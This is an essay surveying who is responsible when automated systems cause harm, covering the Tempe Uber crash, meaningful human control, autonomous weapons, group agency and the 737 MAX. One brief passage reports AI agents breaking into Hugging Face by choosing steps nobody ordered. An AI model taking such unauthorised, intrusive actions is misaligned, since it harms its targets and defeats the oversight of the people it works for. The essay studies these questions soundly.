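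In some stories the main driver was steering safely and the second swerved into the pedestrian. People then blamed the one who had erred, by about 64 points more in the first study, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had erred. In those cases people blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points) |
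|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Shared cars, compared with ordinary and fully automated ones | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story written as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, representative sample of Americans | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The bias is much smaller in the representative sample, where the machine scored about 66 and the human about 68. Awad and colleagues argue that the bias may lead juries to let manufacturers off too lightly, but a gap of 2.6 points would hardly sway a jury. They also found that a machine received 68 points when the other driver was a machine, but only 53 to 57 when the other driver was human, though the machine behaved identically in both cases. Part of that drop is reasonable, because a company that built both drivers is responsible for two errors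 instead of one.

It would be stronger evidence of a mistake if people blamed someone they knew could not have acted. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink reports that people in simulated driving studies did this, holding the driver responsible even when they knew it was unreasonable. Many participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, held themselves mainly responsible for any bad outcome because they steered the conversation.

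### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can protect the system in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the reputations of the technology and the people who built and managed it.

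One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error. The presidential commission found deep problems in management and training, but it also blamed "human failures" more than the equipment. Elish points to decisions made far from the control room. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filters that set off the accident but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money.

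Her other main example, Air France 447, fits less well. One way to check whether operators had any real control is to see how others did in the same position. The Davis-Besse operators made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, which suggests that the training and instruments were at fault. But other A330 crews who lost their speed readings kept control of their aircraft, so the crew of Flight 447 had more control than the comparison with a crumple zone implies.

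### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The next day the city's police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a person or the computer was driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, came to a very different conclusion in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. It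 identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The system warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The board compared her conduct with that of the company and the state, but only she faced criminal charges.

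| Party | What the board found | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Failed to watch the road, which was the probable cause | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and did little about their predictable loss of attention | A county prosecutor found no basis for charges in 2019 |
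| Arizona | Oversaw the testing of automated vehicles too loosely | None |

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez was not punished for something outside her control, since the board judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to brake. But Uber also had a great deal of control and had used it badly. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras that faced them. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

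Criminal charges need a specific offence and strong proof, so a company that is not prosecuted may still have done something wrong. But the decision not to prosecute affects what the public remembers. Someone who knew only the court record could easily conclude that one distracted woman caused the crash.

### Crediting machines with intentions

People can also make the opposite mistake of attributing control to a machine and overlooking the people behind it. The statement that the car "failed to recognise" Herzberg is true, but it leaves out the engineers who had not planned for people crossing there. Abbink objects even to the phrase "autonomous systems", because people develop every such system, put it into service and sometimes misuse it. The mistake can also help people avoid blame. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely on statistical risk tables when they release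 people before trial, because part of the blame will then fall on the table if a released person commits a crime.

Conversational AI makes it easier to misjudge who is in control. An American musician in Beacock and colleagues' study said it felt as though "the AI is invested in my growth". A chatbot encourages her largely because of how a company trained it, and she is more likely to ask what the company wants from her if she keeps that in mind.

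Abbink's position can also go too far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose many steps that nobody at OpenAI had ordered, so an account that mentioned only the staff would leave out how the break-in happened. An accurate account would include both the agents' choices and who gave them the task, the access and the freedom to act.

### Evidence that can correct either mistake

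Logs can show who did what and when. In Tempe, the car's records and the data from Vasquez's phone overturned the police chief's first impression and were evidence against both the operator and the company. But even unaltered logs record only what happened, so they cannot by themselves show what anyone could have done.

For that, someone has to compare acting with not acting. Psychologists express the difference that an action makes as

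ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

Clark and Wohl give the example of a lift with a disabled "door close" button that most people press anyway. Suppose the door closes within five seconds on 16 of the 20 times a passenger presses the button, and on 8 of the 10 times she doesn't. The difference between the two rates, ΔP, is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the button does nothing. A passenger who always presses it never learns how often the door closes without it, so the button seems to work 80% of the time. Conversely, an operator who never overrides a machine does not find out whether she could, and may wrongly conclude that the machine is in charge.

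To test whether a party could have prevented a fatal crash, investigators can simulate it with one thing changed, as Volvo did, or put other trained people in the same position. It is best to ask this about each party separately, because evidence that one could have prevented a death does not clear the other. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, and so, in most of the simulations, would the car's factory-installed automatic braking, which Uber had switched off.

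## When is a person's control enough to make that person responsible?

In Tempe, investigators could name people who could have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death but failed to. When a machine learns from experience, there may be no such person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because responsibility requires control and nobody has enough control over these machines. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers who wanted to avoid that outcome have had to work out how much control, and what kind, a person needs to be held responsible.

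### Machines that go on learning

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between maker and owner. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an owner who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. Sometimes nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on the radio signals, and it falls into a hole.

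Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this vehicle falls into a hole, it is not because the technician gave a wrong command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision came from experience the vehicle had collected on Mars. Matthias applies the same reasoning to a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and to a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then injures a child.

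He gives two technical reasons why nobody could have prevented such errors. People cannot read what a neural network has learned, so they can only test it from outside. A machine that keeps learning while in use also has to try things out, so some of its errors are part of how it improves. He concludes that society must either do without these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

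Matthias is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for an error that nobody could foresee. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it much more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Suppose a rural clinic tests 1,000 people, ten of whom have cancer, and the program finds all ten but also flags a tenth of the healthy people. The designers could say beforehand that about 99 healthy people would get a false alarm, even though nobody could say which ones.

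Matthias objects that a statistic cannot settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against a particular error. This is a fair point about who is to blame for one patient's false alarm. But the designers can still be held responsible for choosing the error rate, and the clinic for failing to arrange a second test for the 109 people the program flagged. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a machine keeps changing while in use, because then nobody may know even the error rate.

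### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use such weapons. He reasoned that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon all fail this test. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Governments still have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

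Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define such control in a way engineers could use. They first argued that being present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" and affects what happens, but lacks the information and options to control it.

They then borrowed from compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain those actions. On this view, responsibility does not require a uniquely human power to act independently of earlier causes, so a person who hands part of a decision to a machine does not automatically stop being responsible for it.

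The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it, which means that the process that leads to the action is her own and responds to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise strong reasons for acting differently, and at least sometimes to act on them. An agoraphobe may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but find it almost impossible, so he lacks guidance control over staying indoors.

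A person's decision-making process is her own if she sees, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly resent or praise her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the choice, whereas a victim of brainwashing acts on someone else's reasons.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

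- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may fairly hold that person to account for its effects.

Tracking relies on a test that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised for knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts the Wimbledon final and a television channel shows last year's final instead, in which Federer beat Nadal. A fan who thinks she is watching this year's match concludes that Federer has won. Federer wins this year's final too, so her belief is true, but she does not know it, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. Similarly, a weapon's sensors track the presence of children at a target only if they would detect children who were there and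 would not register any if there were none. The weapon must also track its commander's reasons. If she would call off the attack because of the children, the weapon must not fire.

A system can give good results and still fail this test. In one experiment, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. Suppose that 95 of 100 wolf photographs have snow in them and only 5 of 100 husky photographs do. A program that detects only snow will get 190 of the 200 right. If it is then given huskies in snow and wolves on grass, it will get every one wrong. Testing it on more photographs like the original 200 would never reveal the cause. Testers have to change the relevant feature, here the snow, and keep everything else the same.

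Tracing is familiar from cases in which someone loses control through an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a machine does can trace back to many people. A pilot cannot examine the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in the split second when it acts. He should make sure beforehand that it will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of them did the job badly, that person may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

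Tracing fails if one person understands the system and a different person feels responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even if everyone means well.

Better training for commanders could close the gap, but they would have a lot to learn. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, the civilians nearby, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a general can judge all this merely because official procedures require it.

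### A self-driving car on an icy night

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in a passage quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), consider why a self-driving car might steer right. The driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call reasons close to the action, such as leaving the motorway, proximal reasons, and more remote ones, such as doing well at work, distal reasons. Baum and colleagues report Mecacci's point that a car can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still fail to respond to a distal one, such as the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly.

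Suppose a car always picks the fastest route, and one winter night it takes an icy hill road to save four minutes. We can change one thing at a time to see which reasons the car tracks.

| What changes | Whose reason it is | What the car does | Does it track the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | The pedestrian's, and everyone's | Brakes | Yes |
| The speed limit drops | The legislators' | Slows down | Yes |
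| The driver asks for an earlier exit | The driver's | Takes it | Yes |
| The driver now cares more about safety than about time | The driver's | Takes the hill road anyway | No |

The car may handle every bend correctly until it skids. The manufacturer could solve the problem by letting the driver choose between the fastest and the safest route, or by keeping the car off icy roads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that restricting where a machine operates can also achieve tracking. A car that copes badly with cyclists can be under meaningful human control if it uses only lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

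Suppose the car skids and injures someone. The engineers knew that the software ignored ice when choosing routes, but they expected the driver to deal with that. The driver accepted that she was responsible, but she assumed the software checked for ice. Tracing fails here for the same reason as with the weapon. If the dealer had shown her how the car chooses routes and she had still let it take the hill road, we could trace responsibility back to her.

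A warning on page 300 of the manual would also put a driver "in a position to understand", but only barely, and the definition does not specify how easy understanding has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence of what drivers can do and are motivated to do, and new training and licences where drivers fall short. Otherwise the person in the driving seat could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

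Engineers have begun to measure human control numerically. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a model that scores how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exert over it. A low score for the driver would be a useful warning, but someone first has to decide whose control to measure.

### Whose reasons should a system track?

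Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which people's reasons a system must track. They suggest that a self-driving car should obey all the traffic laws and some unwritten driving customs, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. A car that refuses to speed for an impatient owner can therefore be under meaningful human control. Choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision, so two people who accept the theory can still disagree about whether a particular car satisfies it.

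Veluwenkamp also found that "reasons" in the tracking condition could mean motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, and the day stays dry, she has a motivating reason but the weather gives her no normative one. Others who developed the tracking condition had written about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

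Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because the theory gets much of its appeal from accounts of personal responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

This reading makes it harder to say who is in control. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone should maximise total happiness, so a reason for one person to prevent a crash is equally a reason for everybody else. If they are right, a car that responds to this reason is tracking the reasons of the driver, the engineer and the regulator, and we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible.

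Veluwenkamp identifies three possible solutions. Supporters of the theory could reject moral views like utilitarianism, or they could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for them. He prefers the third, which is to use tracking only to judge the system and tracing to identify who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The head of a research group has a reason to protect her students' supervision meetings that a stranger lacks, so an AI agent that responds to it is tracking her reason in particular. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone holds such a role. They also end up identifying the responsible person mainly by role, which brings them close to Veluwenkamp's solution.

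Tracking normative reasons is also a poor test of control in some cases. Yampolskiy's car drives its passenger to a gym unasked. If a workout really would do her good, the car responds to a normative reason, yet she has lost control of where she is going. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under her control because it serves her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If tracking concerned only normative reasons, the weapon would fail the condition, although she is plainly to blame. Responding to good reasons therefore shows that a system behaves well, but to find out whether a particular person controls it, we have to ask whether it would act differently if her aims changed.

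### Blame or acceptable risk?

Baum and colleagues think the main task is to close a control gap, which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, rather than looking for someone to blame for the harm. A hospital could appoint an official to take the blame for a dangerous diagnostic program without making its patients any safer. Conversely, there may be nobody to blame for a rare false alarm from a program that everyone had good reason to use. Aiming for acceptable risk also makes sense even if, as some philosophers argue, responsibility gaps don't exist.

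But making a system acceptably safe does not give an explanation to the people it still injures, even though there are fewer of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody it is fair to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affects, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who is aware and motivated enough to prevent the harm.

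Victims can receive money even if nobody is to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have argued that users of self-driving cars are responsible collectively, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Baum and colleagues argue that anyone who sets an AI agent to work must answer for harm it causes by justifying how they set it up, even if they did nothing wrong. They call this duty strict moral answerability and keep it separate from blame. If a person's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong recipient, that person must answer for whether their instructions protected what their role required them to protect and whether they inspected the agent's work often enough, regardless of whether they foresaw that message.

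The same approach would help with Matthias's robot dog. The manufacturer could explain why a robot that experiments with its own gait had no speed limit, and the parents could explain why they let it run near a small child. They can give these explanations even if nobody foresaw that the robot would gallop.

### Can a highly autonomous weapon be under human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a highly autonomous machine can still be under meaningful human control, because its controller need not be close to the action in time or space. Other writers on weapons disagree about how close the controller must be. Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that nobody has to be present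 at the attack, but they doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. In 2018 they also judged that robots could not tell apart the kinds of people on a battlefield well enough to start attacks there without supervision.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can have morally adequate control over AI weapons, even if a person approves every attack. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software would offer a list of "objects of interest" for the operator to choose from. She argues that such systems leave too little room for moral judgement, for three reasons:

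- **Thinking:** people under time pressure rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which passes over doubt and missing evidence, and they tend to trust the computer.
- **Knowledge:** an operator who gets a discriminatory order from a human commander may know enough about that person to challenge it, but she cannot see how the software reached its recommendation. Frequent updates also stop her from learning how it behaves.
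- **Time:** some systems complete an engagement within seconds, and software that predicts threats creates a sense of urgency.

Schwarz also starts from Fischer and Ravizza, who require the process behind a decision to be the person's own. She thinks the weapon's software shapes the operator's process too much for it to be the operator's own. If she is right, requiring a human decision before each attack, as Asaro does, would not be enough. She also fears that soldiers who work this way will lose their skill at moral judgement. Still, she thinks the legal principle of meaningful human control is useful because it resists the pressure for ever more autonomy.

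Designers can reply that people should make the judgement when they have time for it. Calvert lists three proposals for weapons, in which a person confines the weapon to a defined set of tasks and places, controls every critical event, or watches the weapon throughout and intervenes when necessary. Schwarz's objection applies most to constant watching and least to confinement. Suppose a ship's officers decide in harbour that its automatic guns may fire only at objects that approach less than 100 metres above the water. The officers could take weeks to choose this rule, and it would have protected Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing when the *Vincennes* shot it down. But the guns would also ignore a missile that dives from above.

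This reply works much less well for weapons aimed at people. Schwarz points out that a soldier may spare an enemy out of pity, a decision that nobody programmed. Nobody can make that decision weeks in advance, because it depends on the particular person in the soldier's sights. Baum and colleagues advise postponing the use of agents that people cannot properly oversee, which leads here to much the same conclusion as Schwarz's argument. Competition between armies makes this restraint harder, because if speed wins battles, each side has a reason to loosen the limits it set in peacetime.

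### Is more control always better?

Matthias and Schwarz both consider the loss of human control regrettable. Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who controls what. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself. If a person or organisation acts through an AI system, controlling the system can be a kind of extended self-control. A military unit that loses control of its AI weapons lacks discipline, much like a driver who drinks too much and loses control of the car.

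Control over another person, however, is usually wrong, and Nyholm thinks this raises a problem for robots that look and behave like people. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks a lifelike one can represent a person. Wanting complete control over it then expresses something objectionable, even if the robot has no mind and cannot be wronged. But giving up control over such a robot may be unsafe, so he recommends not building humanoid robots without a strong reason. One possible reason is therapy, and therapists have tried a humanoid robot called Kaspar with autistic children.

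The philosopher Daniela Vacek answers that hardly anyone wants complete control, even over a person. A jealous man may want to decide what his partner wears, but not how often she blinks. People want considerable control, and considerable control over others is often acceptable. A research project leader makes sure the team does its work, and teachers stop pupils from smoking in class. Each role also limits this control, so an employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion. Similarly, the owner of an emotional-support robot may make sure it is safe and does its job, but should not make it hurt people. Vacek therefore asks why control over a humanoid robot should resemble the jealous man's control more than the employer's.

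The law often makes employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work, although no employer controls everything an employee does. Considerable control can therefore be enough to make someone liable for compensation, but whether they are to blame still depends on what they knew and could have done.

Vacek's answer is convincing for everyday supervision, but safety may require more than supervision. Nyholm's dimensions of control include the power to change or stop a thing, and no employer may rewrite an employee's goals or switch her off. Employees also agree to their jobs and can resign. If a robot has no mind, using these powers on it wrongs nobody, and a manufacturer can remove most of the symbolic problem by giving it a less human shape. If a robot did have a mind, changing its shape would not help, and its owner would need a much better justification for using them than an employer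 has for checking an employee's work.

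## Can an organisation control a system that no one inside it controls?

An employer can supervise all its staff even if none of them could run the whole operation alone. An airline's pilots cannot overhaul its engines, its mechanics cannot land its aircraft, and its directors can rarely do either, yet the aircraft routinely arrive safely. Some researchers conclude that the airline as a whole has control that none of its members has. Others suspect that talk of collective control hides the fact that a few people are in charge, or that nobody is.

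### How a ship's crew works out where it is

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard an American Navy helicopter carrier. Near land, the crew fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and phone the bearings to a colleague, who logs them. Another sailor, the plotter, draws each bearing as a line on the chart. Three lines usually form a small triangle around the ship's position, and a large triangle suggests that somebody made a mistake.

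The sailors who take the bearings do not need to know where the ship is, and the plotter does not need to see the landmarks. Hutchins therefore argued that the team and its instruments work out the position together, an idea known as distributed cognition. He described airline cockpits in the same way. Before landing, the crew looks up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight and sets small markers at those speeds on the speed dial. Neither pilot then has to remember the speeds, because both can compare the needle with the markers.

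One day the ship lost power as it entered harbour, and the compass that gave true bearings stopped working. For each landmark, the team now had to add four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

A ship's true heading is its compass heading corrected for deviation, which is the effect of the ship's own magnetism, and for variation, which is the difference between magnetic and true north. Adding the relative bearing, the angle between the bow and a landmark, gives the landmark's true bearing. The heading is the same for every landmark sighted at that moment, so working it out once reduces the work for three landmarks from nine additions to five. The plotter and the sailor with the log kept changing how they divided the sums until, after a few dozen calculations, they settled into an efficient routine that neither had planned.

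A group can therefore know things that no member knows, and can improve its methods without anyone designing the improvement. Hutchins showed that a crew can share the sensing and calculating in a feedback loop, but because the captain still chose the destination, his work leaves open whether a group can also set the goal.

### Groups that hold positions of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can control a system that no one inside it controls. On their account, a group is an agent if it has a view of the world, has aims, and acts on that view to pursue its aims. They argue that the group's view is not just what most members think, because majority opinion is often incoherent.

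Suppose a company will release a product only if it meets three conditions, and a board of three has to judge them.

| Member | Are the tests complete? | Does the monitoring work? | Can staff stop it? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on the release, every member votes against it. If it votes on the conditions instead, each one passes by two to one, and the company's rule then requires a release that every member opposes. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any combination of sensible opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question alike. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore give up one of these three requirements, and may then end up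 committed to something its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right, which others can hold responsible.

Such a procedure lets a company pursue one policy for decades even as its staff changes. It also lets a company release something that everyone on its board considers unsafe, without anyone breaking a rule.

### Why anyone on a carrier's deck can stop the flying

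In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their best-known case was the flight deck of American aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart among fuel, weapons and running engines. Many of the crew are barely twenty, and a large share of them leave every year. The researchers found that the hierarchy was strict on paper, but when the deck got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking first, and superiors did not punish mistaken stops.

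To see how much this rule matters, suppose five people are watching an operation. Each notices a real danger 60% of the time and, 5% of the time, sees a danger that isn't there.

| Rule | Real dangers that lead to a stop | Safe operations stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can stop it | 99% | 23% |
| Three of the five must agree | 68% | 0.1% |

The carrier can tolerate mistaken stops because a few minutes without flying do little harm. The 99% is a best case because it depends on the five making their mistakes independently, and people who have had the same briefing often miss the same thing.

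### Many hands and normal accidents

In large organisations such as governments, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands". He held that officials are personally responsible for what they contributed, provided that it made a difference and that they knew, or should have known, what it would lead to. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organisation, which excuses everyone in it.

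In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow classed systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties is bound to have some accidents however good its staff are, and he called them normal for that reason. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

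Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. Unexpected combinations call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central rules that everyone follows immediately. A nuclear plant needs both, so Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

The carrier crews did manage both, by following strict routines in quiet periods and passing authority to the expert in busy ones. But the researchers chose carriers for their good safety record, so they cannot show that these habits produced it. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen, and so no number of safe years can refute it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test both theories against the records of American nuclear forces, which had never had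 an accidental nuclear detonation, and found many narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota fired at an intruder, probably a bear, and the sabotage alarm that followed set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin. Pilots there headed for take-off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The incident resembles the accidents Perrow described, except that one person still had time to intervene.

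### Civil aviation and the 737 MAX

Airlines provide a better test because people have counted the deaths for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) put the worldwide risk of dying at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968 to 1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, about 39 times lower. Over the same period, aircraft became more complex and the skies more crowded. On a simple reading, Perrow's theory would not predict this drop in risk.

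No single airline made commercial flying as safe as it is today. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and regulators usually waive the penalty. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of a type. This feedback loop runs through several organisations, and it has a clear goal and results that anyone can count.

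An organisation can still fail to act on warnings in its own data. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of 15,214 earlier occasions, in just over three years, when a helicopter and an airliner had come close near Reagan National Airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

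The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case, because the company and the regulator both failed at their main task. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down. The software read only one sensor at a time, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives reconstructed the history in 2020.

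| When | What somebody knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic | Boeing went on assuming that pilots would respond in about four seconds |
| 2015 | A Boeing engineer asked whether relying on one sensor was a weakness | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 2016 | Boeing gave the software much more power at low speed | FAA staff who did not know of the change let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual |
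| December 2018 | After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have up to 15 more in its lifetime without a fix | The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one |

Thompson's problem of many hands is easy to see here, because mostly different people knew about the slow test pilot, the stronger software and the missing manual pages. Perrow's theory fits less well, since one broken sensor is a simple failure and an engineer had asked about it three years before it killed anyone. He had no power to stop anything. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superior to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing did not halt it, and Pierson lacked the kind of authority that lets a sailor stop operations on a carrier's deck.

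American prosecutors charged one person, the chief technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA over the manual, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Regulators around the world recovered control at a level above Boeing. They grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months, until the software had been changed to compare two sensors.

### Technical and institutional control

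Regulators could have grounded the 737 MAX on any day after the first crash, but what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control was missing. They distinguish it from technical control, which is people's ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. They define control as the capacity of such people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in while that can still change the outcome, and to answer for it if they fail to. A warning or an audit report does not meet this definition. In their view, people give control away one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse, rather than AI taking it from them.

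They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a way of stopping that people have used or tested, or an honest statement that they have done neither. On speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish how long each generation of a system took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The comparison is meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next system before it has dealt with serious findings about the last. They do not treat the comparison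 as a measure of safety, since a long review can be a bad one.

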